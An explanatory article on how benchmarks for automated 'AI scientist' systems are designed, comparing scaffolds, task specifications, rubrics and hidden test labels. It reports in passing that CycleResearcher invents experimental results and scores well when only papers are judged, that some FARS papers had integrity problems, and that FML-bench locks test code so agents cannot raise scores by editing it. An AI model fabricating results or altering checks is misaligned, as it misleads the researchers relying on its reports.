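# How benchmarks for AI scientists are built and how systems are compared fairly

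## What is an AI scientist, and what can a benchmark of one measure?

An AI scientist is a software system, built on a large language model, that carries out several stages of research with little or no human help. Given a topic, a set of papers or a dataset, it typically proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and returns a report. A benchmark for such systems is a fixed set of research tasks and a procedure for scoring their output.

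Attempts to automate scientific work are older than language models. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, describe DENDRAL, a program that Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed in 1965. It inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra using explicit rules that a chemist could inspect step by step. Current systems cover far more of the research process and are much harder to inspect. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) combined all the steps from idea to finished machine-learning paper in one program, for less than $15 a paper. Eighteen months later, the company Analemma ran its Fully Automated Research System, FARS, for more than 417 hours, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026). Its developers, Tang, Sun and colleagues, report in *FARS* (2026) that the run produced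 166 complete papers. Volunteers who reviewed 140 of them found some strong work, along with narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems.

### The stages of research

Most descriptions of AI scientists include an idea, an experiment design, code, execution, analysis, writing and review, though there is no official list of research stages. Lu and colleagues' system, now usually known as AI Scientist v1, covers all of these stages. It prompts a language model for research ideas, each with an experiment plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then discards ideas that are too close to papers in the Semantic Scholar database. A coding assistant, Aider, lists the experiments and edits the code. If a run crashes or times out, the system sends Aider the error message to try again, up to four times. After each experiment, Aider writes notes on the results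 and plans the next one, for up to five rounds. It then draws the figures and fills in a conference template section by section. Finally, a reviewer program built on the GPT-4o model scores the paper by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Other developers divide the work differently. FARS has four stages. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) presents Data-to-Paper, a system for statistical studies with 17 steps. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name with 23. The order can also vary, since AutoResearchClaw can go back from a failed experiment to a new hypothesis.

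A system can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, which matters for measurement. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, scores whether code runs separately from whether its results are correct. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), notes that one configuration of Claude produced programs that ran properly on 92.2% of the tasks but solved only 32.4% of them, even counting the best of three attempts.

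### The model and the scaffold

Each of these systems has two parts. The backbone model is the language model that does the reasoning and writing. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the code, prompts and tools around it. The simplest scaffold is a loop that formats a prompt, passes the model's reply to a tool such as a Python interpreter, adds the tool's output to the conversation, and repeats until a stopping condition holds. A research scaffold adds features such as fixed stages, literature search, or separate prompts for a "postdoc" and an "engineer".

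Researchers disagree about how much each part contributes. Ríos-García and colleagues did more than 25,000 runs with three models in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, then fitted a statistical model of success. The backbone model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task environment and its breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

Both scaffolds in that study were thin, general-purpose loops, and the share of variance due to scaffolds depends partly on how much the scaffolds differ. Larger differences in scaffold can produce much larger differences in score. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a set of 2024 results from MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past competitions from the machine-learning site Kaggle. With GPT-4o as the backbone, the paper's own AIDE scaffold reached medal level in 8.7% of attempts, the general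 agent OpenHands in 4.4%, and a third scaffold, MLAB, in 0.8%. With AIDE held fixed, the rate ran from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 to 16.9% for o1-preview. In that test, the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model.

Stronger models do not always make the choice of scaffold matter less. In software engineering, the gap between scaffolds did narrow. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same narrowing on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, but did not find it. Scaffold choice changed the accuracy of a single Opus model by as much as 28 percentage points, and at the harder level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

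Part of the explanation may be that a scaffold changes how the model works. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines this on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of published papers. Agents fixed broken code directly 82% of the time in the Codex CLI scaffold and 49% of the time in the CORE-Agent scaffold, where they more often resorted to rewriting it. On tasks where agents tried both strategies, direct fixes succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. To isolate the effect of either one, an experimenter has to hold the other fixed, as Liu and colleagues did by running every system in their comparison on GPT-5.3-codex.

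### The systems that recur in comparisons

AI Scientist v1 needs a human-written code template for each topic, a small working experiment that it modifies. Its successor, AI Scientist v2, doesn't need a template. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree search over experiments, in which the system debugs branches that crash and extends those that look promising. The developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another major machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, high enough that the workshop would have accepted it from a human author.

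AIDE, which appears in some comparisons as AIDE-ML, also searches a tree, but its goal is narrower. Jiang and colleagues define the problem as

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} h(s),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible scripts and $h(s)$ is the score of script $s$ on some metric, such as accuracy on validation data. AIDE drafts a few scripts, scores them, and then repeatedly repairs a broken one or makes a single change to the best one so far. At the end it returns the script with the highest score. The procedure involves no literature review and no paper.

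In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a person supplies the research idea and some notes, and the system reviews the literature, runs experiments and writes a report. The person can comment at each stage or stay out of it. Accounts conflict on how well the system works without human help. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes an autonomous mode that runs the entire pipeline, but Liu and colleagues excluded Agent Laboratory from their comparison because, they said, it does not deliver end-to-end execution when every system gets equivalent inputs. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) did produce papers with it, and automated reviewers accepted five, the most for any of the six systems in that study.

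AI-Researcher (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from 10 to 15 reference papers that its users provide, with or without an idea to pursue. It finds related code repositories, implements a method and writes it up. Data-to-Paper starts from an annotated dataset and, optionally, a research goal. It proposes hypotheses that the data could test, runs the statistics, and can link each number in the paper to the line of code that produced it.

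Unlike the other systems, CycleResearcher runs no experiments. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, trained it to write papers from a bibliography, using simulated reviews from a second model as the training signal. To speed up training, they had it invent the experimental results, as they state openly. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, credit it with "the full spectrum of research activities", although the activities they list include no experiment. In their study, in which language models scored the finished papers, CycleResearcher scored higher than both AI Scientists and Data-to-Paper. Scoring only the paper can evidently favour a system that invented its results.

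AutoResearchClaw turns a research idea into a paper. It has several agents argue over hypotheses and results, tries to repair failed experiments, and checks the numbers in the draft against a register of measured values. FARS needs even less from its users. Its developers gave it nine suggested topics and let it choose its own projects.

General coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have no built-in research pipeline, but they often do well. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of 57 computational imaging tasks, gave Claude Code a task description, raw data, a standard prompt, and access to a command line, a file system and a package manager. Claude Code passed 56.1% of the tasks, while the best model in the benchmark's own, more restricted scaffold passed 29.8%. Which coding agent is better depends on the task and the backbone model. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce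 Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code beat Codex by 93.4% to 62.1% at reproducing published results. But Codex did better on the machine-learning research tasks of *ResearchGym* (2026), where both agents ran on earlier models.

| System | Takes in | Produces | Runs experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | Research direction and code template | Paper, code, automated review | Yes |
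| AI Scientist v2 | Short description of a topic | Paper | Yes |
| AIDE-ML | Task description, data and a metric | Best-scoring script | Yes |
| Agent Laboratory | Human research idea and notes | Report and code | Yes |
| AI-Researcher | Reference papers, idea optional | Technical report and code | Yes |
| CycleResearcher | Topic and bibliography | Paper | No, it invents the results |
| Data-to-Paper | Annotated dataset, goal optional | Paper with traceable numbers | Only analyses of the given data |
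| AutoResearchClaw | Research idea | Paper, code and results | Yes |
| FARS | Broad research directions | Paper, code and logs | Yes |
| Claude Code, Codex CLI | Any instructions and files | Whatever the instructions ask for | Yes, when the task requires it |

### What the benchmarks cover

Scoring is simple when a task has a checkable output. MLE-bench compares a system's predictions with hidden test data. A research report can't be checked this way, so benchmarks of longer work usually rely on a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a judge, the person or language model that applies it. One astronomy task in *ResearchClawBench* (2026) uses measurements of black holes to narrow down the possible masses of a hypothetical particle. Its rubric gives a weight of 0.20 to reading in and summarising the measurements correctly, and 0.30 to the curve showing which masses the measurements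 exclude.

Many benchmarks test a single stage, such as proposing ideas or getting published code to run. Gaddipati and colleagues sorted twelve earlier benchmarks by the stages they cover, and only two, Scientist-Bench and MLR-Bench, covered the whole process from idea to writing. A score on one stage can be precise, but it is little evidence of how well a system does the rest of the work. Claude Code's 93.4% in social science was for reproducing results from the original authors' data and code. In *ResearchClawBench*, an agent gets raw data and related literature and has to return code, results and a report. Claude Code had the best average of the seven agents tested there, 21.5 points on a scale where 50 means matching the published paper.

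*ResearchClawBench* tests the whole pipeline in connected runs, so a mistake in the analysis carries over into the report. Some benchmarks offer more than one scope. Liu and colleagues' ARC-Bench can score the experiment stage alone or the full path to a paper. The total number of tasks can mislead readers about how many are used to test the full pipeline. MLR-Bench has 201 tasks, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its end-to-end runs mainly use ten of them.

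A suite combines separate benchmarks and averages the results. AstaBench, for example, combines 11 benchmarks of literature work, coding, data analysis and end-to-end discovery, and its overall score does not measure performance on any single piece of research. Such averages tend to overstate how well a system would carry out a whole project, because every task begins with fresh and correct inputs. A system that succeeds 80% of the time at each of five stages averages 80%, but if the failures are independent, it gets through all five in a row only 33% of the time. The same effect appears in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the subproblems but only 4.6% of the complete problems they belong to.

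Benchmark tasks have grown steadily longer. In 2023 and 2024 the main tests of research ability were machine-learning exercises with a fixed goal, such as MLAgentBench and the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench, where a system trains a model and a program grades the output. Tasks became more open-ended in 2025. MLR-Bench used research questions from conference workshops, and Scientist-Bench compared a system's report with a human paper on the same subject. By 2026 benchmarks had spread beyond machine learning. ResearchClawBench covers ten fields, from astronomy to neuroscience, and NatureBench (2026) has 90 tasks that compare coding agents' results with the best published results in papers from Nature-family journals.

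Unlike Kaggle competitions, longer research tasks have no answer key. *ResearchClawBench* explains that if a benchmark treats a published paper as the correct answer, a system may lose marks for a different but scientifically sensible approach. Without any reference, however, a judge has trouble telling real progress from a plausible but unsupported claim. The systems also need different inputs and produce different outputs. AI Scientist v1 needs a template to edit and Data-to-Paper needs data to analyse, so a written research question alone is not enough for either. When the task calls for a paper, AIDE can produce only a script, while CycleResearcher returns a complete manuscript with made-up results. Ranking these systems together requires deciding what each one may receive, what it must submit, and how to score those that submit nothing.

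## How is a research topic turned into a benchmark task?

A research topic becomes a benchmark task once someone has written a topic specification, which states what the system receives, what it has to find out and how to judge the result. One topic can lead to very different tasks. A specification for "fairness in machine learning" could leave the system to find its own research question or require it to reduce one metric on one dataset.

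### Where topics come from

Benchmark tasks are often built from published papers. A paper supplies a question that experts thought worth answering, often the data, and a result to compare with. The tasks in *ScienceAgentBench* come from 44 peer-reviewed papers, and nine senior PhD students and professors checked them. The drawback is that much of the research is already done, since someone has chosen the question and shown that the data can answer it. A model may also have seen the paper during training.

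Competitions come with data, a metric and a record of how well people did. MLE-bench, for example, awards medals using the score thresholds of the original Kaggle leaderboards. Zhang and colleagues point out that the comparison with the leaderboard is only approximate, because MLE-bench's developers made many of the test sets by splitting off part of the original training data. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) object that competitions mostly reward engineering, such as preparing input features, and neglect basic research problems such as generalisation.

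MLR-Bench takes its topics from conference workshops, which announce questions that a field still considers open. A system can't recall the answer to an open question. But these questions don't come with a dataset, a metric or a known result, so the benchmark's developers or the system must supply them.

Experts can also write questions from scratch. LifeSciBench, one of the benchmarks compared in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), has 750 expert-written questions in the life sciences, many with data files attached. For the first release of its science benchmark, the Terminal-Bench team collected 70 tasks that researchers had proposed on GitHub. The team plans to add and repair tasks in regular releases. Writing questions by hand gives developers the most control over what a task tests, but it takes a lot of expert time. With an open call, the topics also depend on what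 volunteers care about.

Some specifications, such as those in ResearchArena, contain little more than the name of a subject. The system then has to find a question worth asking, a part of research it would skip if it were given the question. But two systems given the same subject may carry out unrelated projects, which makes their results hard to compare.

### What a specification contains

FML-bench has eight machine-learning tasks with fairly complete specifications. For each one, an agent receives a description of the goal and the expected output, a full code repository, suggestions for which files to change, and the commands that train and test the method. The specification also marks code that the agent may not change, so that it can't raise its score by editing the test. Each task has a dataset, a baseline method to beat and a metric. Four of them look like this:

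| Research problem | Data | Baseline | Metric and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | ColoredMNIST, digits whose colour is a misleading clue | Ordinary training (ERM) | Accuracy on a new domain: higher |
| Causality | IHDP, partly simulated data on a treatment | DragonNet | Error in the estimated effect: lower |
| Privacy | CIFAR-10 images | Wide-ResNet-28-2 | Success of an attack on the training data (AUC): close to 0.5, without losing accuracy |
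| Fairness | COMPAS criminal-justice records | Adversarial Debiasing | Gap in error rates between groups: close to zero, without losing accuracy |

A task must specify which values of its metric are better, and "higher" or "lower" is not always enough. In the privacy task, an attacker tries to tell whether a given image was in the training data, and a value of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than chance. A value far below 0.5 would be no safer, because the attacker could reverse every guess. The task also needs its second condition, because a classifier that ignored its input would be perfectly private but could not tell one image from another.

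A specification also has to settle which attempt counts. Zou and colleagues define an agent's performance as its best test result over all $T$ rounds of work,

$$P = \max_{t \in \{1,\dots,T\}} \mathrm{perf}(C_t),$$

where $C_t$ is the code after round $t$. When lower is better, they take the minimum. This rule rewards luck to some extent, because an agent that makes many changes will sometimes hit a good test result by chance. MLRC-Bench, which uses seven machine-learning research competitions, avoids the problem. Its agents choose one version of their code by its score on development data, and only that version goes to the hidden test.

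Developers disagree about how much code to supply. Zou and colleagues provide a working repository because a sound idea can otherwise fail because of a programming mistake. They chose baselines that train and run within two hours and leave room for improvement. ResearchGym supplies a published paper's repository with the paper's method removed. AIRS-Bench, another set of machine-learning tasks, supplies data and test scripts but no solution code. A system that can improve a working baseline may still fail when it has to write all the code itself, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating these starting points as equivalent.

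Limits on time, hardware and money belong in the specification because they change the results. In ResearchGym's first experiments an agent had 12 hours, one A100 graphics processor and $10 of model calls, while AIRS-Bench allows 24 hours on a newer H200. The number of attempts also matters. Giving o1-preview, in the AIDE scaffold, eight attempts at each MLE-bench competition instead of one roughly doubled its medal rate, to 34.1%.

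*RSIBench-Data* (2026) tests how well agents can improve a language model by preparing better training data, and its task specification fixes almost everything else. Every agent works on the same model, with the same training interface, tests and budget. An agent can submit only training data and a few permitted settings, and at the end it picks one of its trained models for the final test. Because so much is fixed, a difference in score is fairly specific evidence of how well the agents prepare data, but the agents make only a narrow set of research decisions.

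### HeurekaBench: from a paper to a question and an answer

*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) defines a task as a triple, $(D, Q, A)$, where $D$ is the experimental datasets, $Q$ is an open-ended question about them, and $A$ is the answer that a judge uses as the reference. The paper applies this scheme to single-cell biology, where researchers measure gene activity in individual cells.

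One benchmark was built from 22 papers published in Nature and Cell journals in 2024 and 2025. A language model extracted ten candidate findings from each paper. Other modules summarised the paper's code, looked for scripts that could support each finding, and combined those scripts into a workflow. Human reviewers then ran the workflow and kept the finding only if the output matched the paper. Of roughly 220 candidates, 41 passed, from 13 of the papers. The other nine papers weren't necessarily wrong, since the models may have assembled the workflows incorrectly. A developer who wants tasks with verified answers will probably have to discard most of the candidates.

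Language models then drafted questions from the 41 findings. The developers filtered out those that a model could answer from memory and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 50 open questions and 50 multiple-choice ones. The open questions deliberately include little about method, so that several analyses can lead to the right answer. A judge model grades each answer to an open question from 1 to 5 by splitting it and the reference answer into separate facts and comparing them. Additional findings don't lower the score unless they contradict the reference.

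The choice of datasets affected which agents could be tested on the full benchmark. Panigrahi and colleagues tested three biology agents, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet. One of them, BixBench-Agent, crashed on large files, so they compared the three only on datasets under 750 MB, which left 22 open questions and 18 multiple-choice ones. Biomni, the only agent that could run the entire benchmark well, averaged 2.58 out of 5 on the open questions with Claude 4 Sonnet.

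### ResearchClawBench: from a paper to a whole study

An answer in HeurekaBench can be a few sentences. In ResearchClawBench, the system has to produce a complete study. Its developers, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, define a task by its five parts:

$$\tau = (q, \mathcal{L}, \mathcal{D}, p^{\star}, \mathcal{A}).$$

Here $q$ is the description the system reads, $\mathcal{L}$ is earlier literature on the subject, $\mathcal{D}$ is the raw data, $p^{\star}$ is a published paper, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the evaluation materials, mainly a rubric based on that paper. The system sees only $q$, $\mathcal{L}$, and $\mathcal{D}$. It returns $y = (\pi, o, r)$, where $\pi$ is its code and the record of running it, $o$ is its intermediate results and figures, and $r$ is its report.

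Experts built the 40 tasks in *ResearchClawBench*, four in each of ten fields. They looked for papers with a clear question, accessible data and some scientific or practical value. They rewrote each paper's question as instructions, gathered the data and earlier literature, and divided the paper's results into weighted criteria. Other experts checked the tasks and removed unsuitable ones. According to the project's documentation, people also reproduced each paper's results from the supplied materials to make sure every criterion was achievable.

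The hypothetical particles in the black-hole task are ultralight bosons, which have extremely small masses. If they exist and their mass is in the right range, they would build up around a spinning black hole and slow its spin, a process called superradiance. A black hole that still spins fast is therefore evidence against particles with masses in that range.

The system receives two data files. One has 10,000 pairs of mass and spin values consistent with the observations of IRAS 09149-6206, a supermassive black hole. The other has 1,838 such pairs for M33 X-7, a much smaller black hole that formed from a star. The system also receives four earlier papers on the subject, but not the target paper, *Getting More Out of Black Hole Superradiance*, or the rubric. In the rubric, summarising the mass and spin data has a weight of 0.20, and the curve of excluded particle masses, which has to cover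 M33 X-7 at a 95% threshold, has a weight of 0.30. The weights add up to 1, so the remaining 0.50 is for using that curve to limit how strongly the particles can interact with each other.

The description instructs the system to use one of the paper's main ideas, a Bayesian model that uses all the mass and spin samples instead of a single best estimate for each black hole. The system still has to work out which combinations of mass and spin superradiance would rule out, apply this to the samples and derive the limits. These remaining steps were still difficult. The best agent on this task, Codex CLI, scored 29.4 out of 100, and the highest score of any system was 33.1, from Claude Opus 4.6.

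### Scores on ResearchClawBench

GPT-5.1 acts as the judge and scores each criterion from 0 to 100. For numerical results, 41 to 50 means roughly as good as the paper, and 51 to 60 means slightly better. For explanations, the same bands refer to the depth and rigour of the argument. The task score is the weighted average. In a physics task on graphene, for example, a report by GPT-5.5 scored 38 for its main figure, where the effect was blurred, 70 for a second figure and 45 for its account of the mechanism. With the weights for that task, the total was

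$$0.5 \times 38 + 0.3 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 45 = 49,$$

or almost level with the paper. The run took 264 seconds and cost $0.99.

A language model can't open files or run code without a scaffold, so the developers wrote a small one, ResearchHarness, to test 17 models on equal terms. It is a basic loop with tools for searching the web, handling files and running commands, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. The developers also tested seven ready-made agents, one in two versions.

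| Scaffold | Backbone model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.5 |
| EvoScientist v0.1.1 | GPT-5.4 | 18.8 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 18.4 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 16.6 |
| ResearchClaw | GPT-5.4 | 16.3 |
| EvoScientist v0.0.4 | GPT-5.4 | 15.5 |
| ARIS Codex | GPT-5.4 | 13.6 |
| Nanobot | GPT-5.4 | 12.8 |
| ResearchHarness | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.7 |
| ResearchHarness | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.9 |
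| ResearchHarness | GPT-5.5 | 17.0 |
| ResearchHarness | GPT-5.4 | 15.3 |

With GPT-5.4, purpose-built scaffolds scored at most 3.5 points higher than the basic loop, and two scored lower. Claude Code had the best average but the top score on only 12 of the 40 tasks. Its field averages ranged from 5.5 in neuroscience to 32.3 in physics. Taking the best agent's score on each task raises the average only to 25.8, because the same tasks tended to be hard for all the agents. Only one of more than 900 individual scores was above 50, the 55.6 that EvoScientist v0.1.1 got on the graphene task.

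Small differences between the models in ResearchHarness deserve some caution because the published averages leave out tasks on which a run crashed. Opus 4.7 crashed on five of the 40 tasks, so its average of 20.7 covers only the other 35. If crashes counted as zero, it would score 18.1, just behind Opus 4.6, which crashed on three tasks and would score 18.4.

The developers also sorted the failures in 280 agent runs into six types. Few runs failed because the code produced nothing usable. Most problems were of three other types: a method that differed from the paper's, figures or numbers that didn't match the paper's evidence, and a missing central finding. In a typical case, a task on random quantum circuits, OpenClaw correctly found that the circuits became less reliable as they grew deeper, but it left out most of the paper's checks and one of its models. It scored 27.45, the highest in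 the first round of tests. The newer version of EvoScientist later reached 47.4.

Some criteria, however, are too specific to separate a scientific error from a harmless difference. In a task on battery models, one criterion required exactly 20 sets of simulated parameters and a total simulation time of 111.50 seconds. The best report used the right sampling method with 500 sets, and the judge gave it 5 out of 100 for that criterion. No system could have worked out the 20 sets or the running time from the scientific question, and the running time would vary between computers. Low scores on ResearchClawBench are therefore partly due to how closely the criteria require a report to match the original study.

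Other specifications reveal too much. One task concerns numerical errors in simulations of merging black holes. Its data description includes the median error, about $4 \times 10^{-4}$, which is the main number in a criterion with a weight of 0.4. The data are also synthetic, drawn by the developers from a distribution with that median. All eight agent configurations scored between 44 and 47.4 on this task, far above their averages.

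Newer systems have raised the top score. On 9 June 2026, Xu (2026), the benchmark's lead author, listed Claude Opus 4.8 in ResearchHarness at 21.1. In July the Qiushi Engine, from Zhejiang University, took first place and Claude Code dropped to third, as Bela reported in *Chinese AI agent Qiushi Engine outperforms Anthropic’s Claude Code in autonomous research*. Qiushi was the only system with an average above 30, according to a summary of the article by UDLAP, a Mexican university. It ran on GPT-5.5, which had scored only 17.0 in ResearchHarness, so the scaffold can apparently matter much more than the first results suggested. The comparison is inexact, though, because ResearchClawBench's dashboard keeps an agent's best score on each task, which favors developers who run their agent more often.

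### Open and tight tasks

The black-hole task could have been much more open-ended or much more narrowly specified. In the table below, the middle version is from ResearchClawBench and the other two are hypothetical.

| Version | What the system is told | What it has to decide | How to grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Find out something new about particles from black holes." | The question, data, method and what would count as a result | Expert or model review of the finished work |
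| Middle | Limit the mass and self-interaction of ultralight bosons using these two datasets and a Bayesian model | The details of the model, the analysis and how to present the evidence | A rubric based on a hidden paper |
| Tight | For each particle mass in this list, calculate the share of M33 X-7 samples that this formula excludes | How to write the code | A program that compares the numbers with a reference |

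The open version tests whether a system can choose a good question. A judge then has to compare the importance of different questions, which experts often disagree about. The outcome may also depend on luck, because a sensible project can end with a null result. In the tight version, anyone can check the answer, but the task is only a programming exercise. The middle version leaves real scientific work to do, but it is also the version where a valid alternative method can lose marks, as in the battery task.

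Some researchers have given systems the same task with different amounts of help. In an experiment with 120 literature surveys, SurveyGen compared three conditions: the system had only a topic, could also retrieve papers automatically, or was given the references and an outline by people. Zhang and colleagues note that the last condition tests how well a system writes with a structure someone else has chosen, not whether it can find sources. CORE-Bench also has three levels. At the easiest, an agent interprets existing results. In *CORE-Bench Hard*, it gets only a paper's code and has to install the software, run everything and find the answers in the output.

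Even modest help can change a score a lot. SciCode's problems come divided into steps, so the system doesn't have to plan the work. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet also received scientific background written by experts, the share of complete problems it solved more than doubled, to 12.3%. A detailed question can also let a system score almost as well without the data as with it. On DiscoveryBench, which scores the hypotheses a system proposes about a dataset, Llama 3 scored 12.1 when it could write code to analyse the data and 11.5 when it had no data.

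Open-ended tasks can be graded without a reference answer, but the grade then measures something narrower. *Dr. Claw* (2026) describes a research assistant built on top of a command-line coding agent. Its developers gave both the assistant and the bare agent three open-ended goals, then used a program to check the resulting files for 21 elements of good practice, such as cross-validation, several models and a section on limitations. Dr. Claw included 95.2% of the elements and the bare agent 87.3%, a difference of five checks out of 63. The whole difference came from three elements, including citations of real related work, which the bare agent never provided. This kind of grading is repeatable and takes few resources, but a study can contain all 21 elements and still reach a wrong or trivial conclusion.

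Physical experiments can provide a stronger check. China Daily's *Zhejiang University unveils Qiushi Engine* (2026) reports a test in which the system received only an open objective and access to an optics platform. Over about 21.5 hours and 206 steps, it proposed four directions, revised its plans after failed experiments, and ended with an optical mechanism for a type of computation used in language models. The experiments tested whether the mechanism worked, but couldn't establish whether it was the best of the four directions or whether another system would have found something more useful.

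Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes SciGym, in which a model designs and runs its own experiments in a simulated biology lab to uncover a hidden mechanism. The developers know the mechanism, so they can grade the answer without prescribing how the model finds it. But they still choose the question, and the model can discover only what they have built into the simulation.

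## How are datasets chosen and known answers kept hidden?

Only SciGym's developers know the mechanisms in its simulated lab, but most benchmarks use real data, and the answer is usually a finding in a paper anyone can download. Developers need data that a system can work with in the time it has, and they have to stop the system from getting the answer without doing the research.

### What a dataset has to provide

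A dataset's licence has to let benchmark developers copy the data, change it (for example, by removing the answers) and share it. Otherwise every team that runs the benchmark must obtain the data separately, sometimes by filling in a form and waiting for approval. *ResearchGym* dropped a paper on 3D object detection partly for this reason. A licence can also restrict how the finished benchmark is used. Meta's *airs-bench* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists the AIRS-Bench task files under a licence that excludes commercial use.

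The 3D detection data also took up more than 300 GB, too much for a run of 12 to 24 hours. ResearchGym's developers rejected experiments that needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory or several days of training. Shrinking a large experiment doesn't always help. One rejected paper used language models with 7 billion parameters. Compressing them to fit would have changed the baseline's score, making comparisons with the published numbers unfair.

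The data must also contain enough signal to show which of two methods is better. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, include a task based on SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems with 300 test questions. The best published method they found gets 94.2% of them right. At that accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.942 \times 0.058}{300}} \approx 0.013,$$

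or 1.3 percentage points. A one-point lead amounts to three questions and could easily be luck.

ResearchGym excluded some papers whose new method beat the baseline by only a point or two, but narrow gaps remain in the tasks it kept. In the continual-learning task, a model has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. The baseline's accuracy is 86.75% and the published method's is 88.01%, so an agent can reach 98% of the published score without improving on the baseline.

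A task can also be so hard that every system fails. On the five hardest AIRS-Bench tasks, 14 agents averaged 0.02 on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Such tasks may become useful as agents improve. The average on code generation, the hardest of the five, rounded to zero, but *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a newer agent whose best run got a raw score of 0.281, well above the published 0.187.

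Finally, the test data has to stay out of the system's reach. Otherwise many attempts can produce a good score by luck, as in FML-bench. In an experiment by the company Bespoke Labs, agents could submit as often as they liked for 24 hours and received a score on separate validation data each time, but never saw their test scores. ResearchGym is less strict, since an agent can run the grading script while it works.

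### Prepared data and raw data

A small, built-in dataset mainly tests modelling. In the SVAMP task, the agent gets a description of every column, an example row and the line of code that loads the data, so it doesn't have to find the data, work out what the columns mean or decide which measurements to trust. With raw experimental data, these decisions are part of the research, and one bad decision can spoil the result however good the model is. Even opening the files can be difficult, as it was for the biology agent that crashed on HeurekaBench's larger datasets.

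Some evidence suggests that agents are weaker at this kind of work. One ResearchGym task is about splitting materials-science text into the units that a language model reads. For the original paper, researchers collected thousands of documents to build a new dataset. The agents never tried this and wrote pattern-matching rules instead. Similarly, in five computer-vision tasks in *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents did better when they could generate their own test images than when they had to set up an external dataset, although with so few tasks other differences could explain the gap.

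In *ARAC*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe ARAC-Bench, a benchmark in which a system chooses datasets for a research proposal. Up to 5 of the 100 points depend on whether the system's scripts download and load the data, so a plausible but invented dataset earns none of these points.

### Hidden labels

A system can get the answer from its training data, a web search, the code it receives or the wording of the task. For prediction tasks, developers first remove the correct outputs, called labels, from the test data.

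Kaggle hides the test labels in its competitions and often never releases them, so *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) had to re-split the training data for many of its 75 competitions. Engineers picked those competitions from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025).

Re-splitting weakens the comparison with human medals. The agent has fewer training examples than the human competitors had, and the grader uses different test examples, but the medal thresholds stay the same. If the new test set is easier or harder than the original, a model can earn a medal it would have missed in the real competition, or miss one it would have earned. Chan and colleagues did check example solutions on the new data, according to Zhang and colleagues. A model may also have seen public write-ups of winning solutions in training, which hiding the labels does not prevent.

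Newer systems have since surpassed the 16.9% medal rate that o1-preview reached in 2024. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that by October 2025 a system called FM Agent had beaten every baseline in its developers' comparison on all of the benchmark's measures. The developers suggest that it can outperform most human machine-learning researchers on some complex tasks, but medals on re-split data are too weak a comparison with humans to establish that.

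AIRS-Bench also hides labels, but its data come from research papers. Lupidi and colleagues prepared about 100 tasks and kept 20, chosen so that each agent's average score on them was within 0.02 of its average on all the tasks. Later agents played no part in the choice, so their averages may not match as closely. Besides the test labels, the researchers withhold the best published score and any description of the method that achieved it.

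To combine different metrics, Lupidi and colleagues use a normalised score,

$$\mathrm{NS} = \frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\min})}{\phi(s_{\mathrm{pub}})-\phi(s_{\min})}, \qquad \phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s-s_{\mathrm{opt}}|,$$

where $s$ is the agent's result, $s_{\min}$ the worst result from any agent, $s_{\mathrm{pub}}$ the best published result and $s_{\mathrm{opt}}$ a perfect result. Going from 90% to 99% accuracy therefore counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. A run with no valid submission gets zero.

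The 14 agents, each a combination of a model and a scaffold, averaged 0.21, and the best averaged 0.40. On average, only 55.1% of their runs produced a valid submission. On four tasks, at least one run beat the published result. One of these tasks was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. An agent combined two language models and reached 93.1% accuracy on it, against 90.5% for the published method, which used one.

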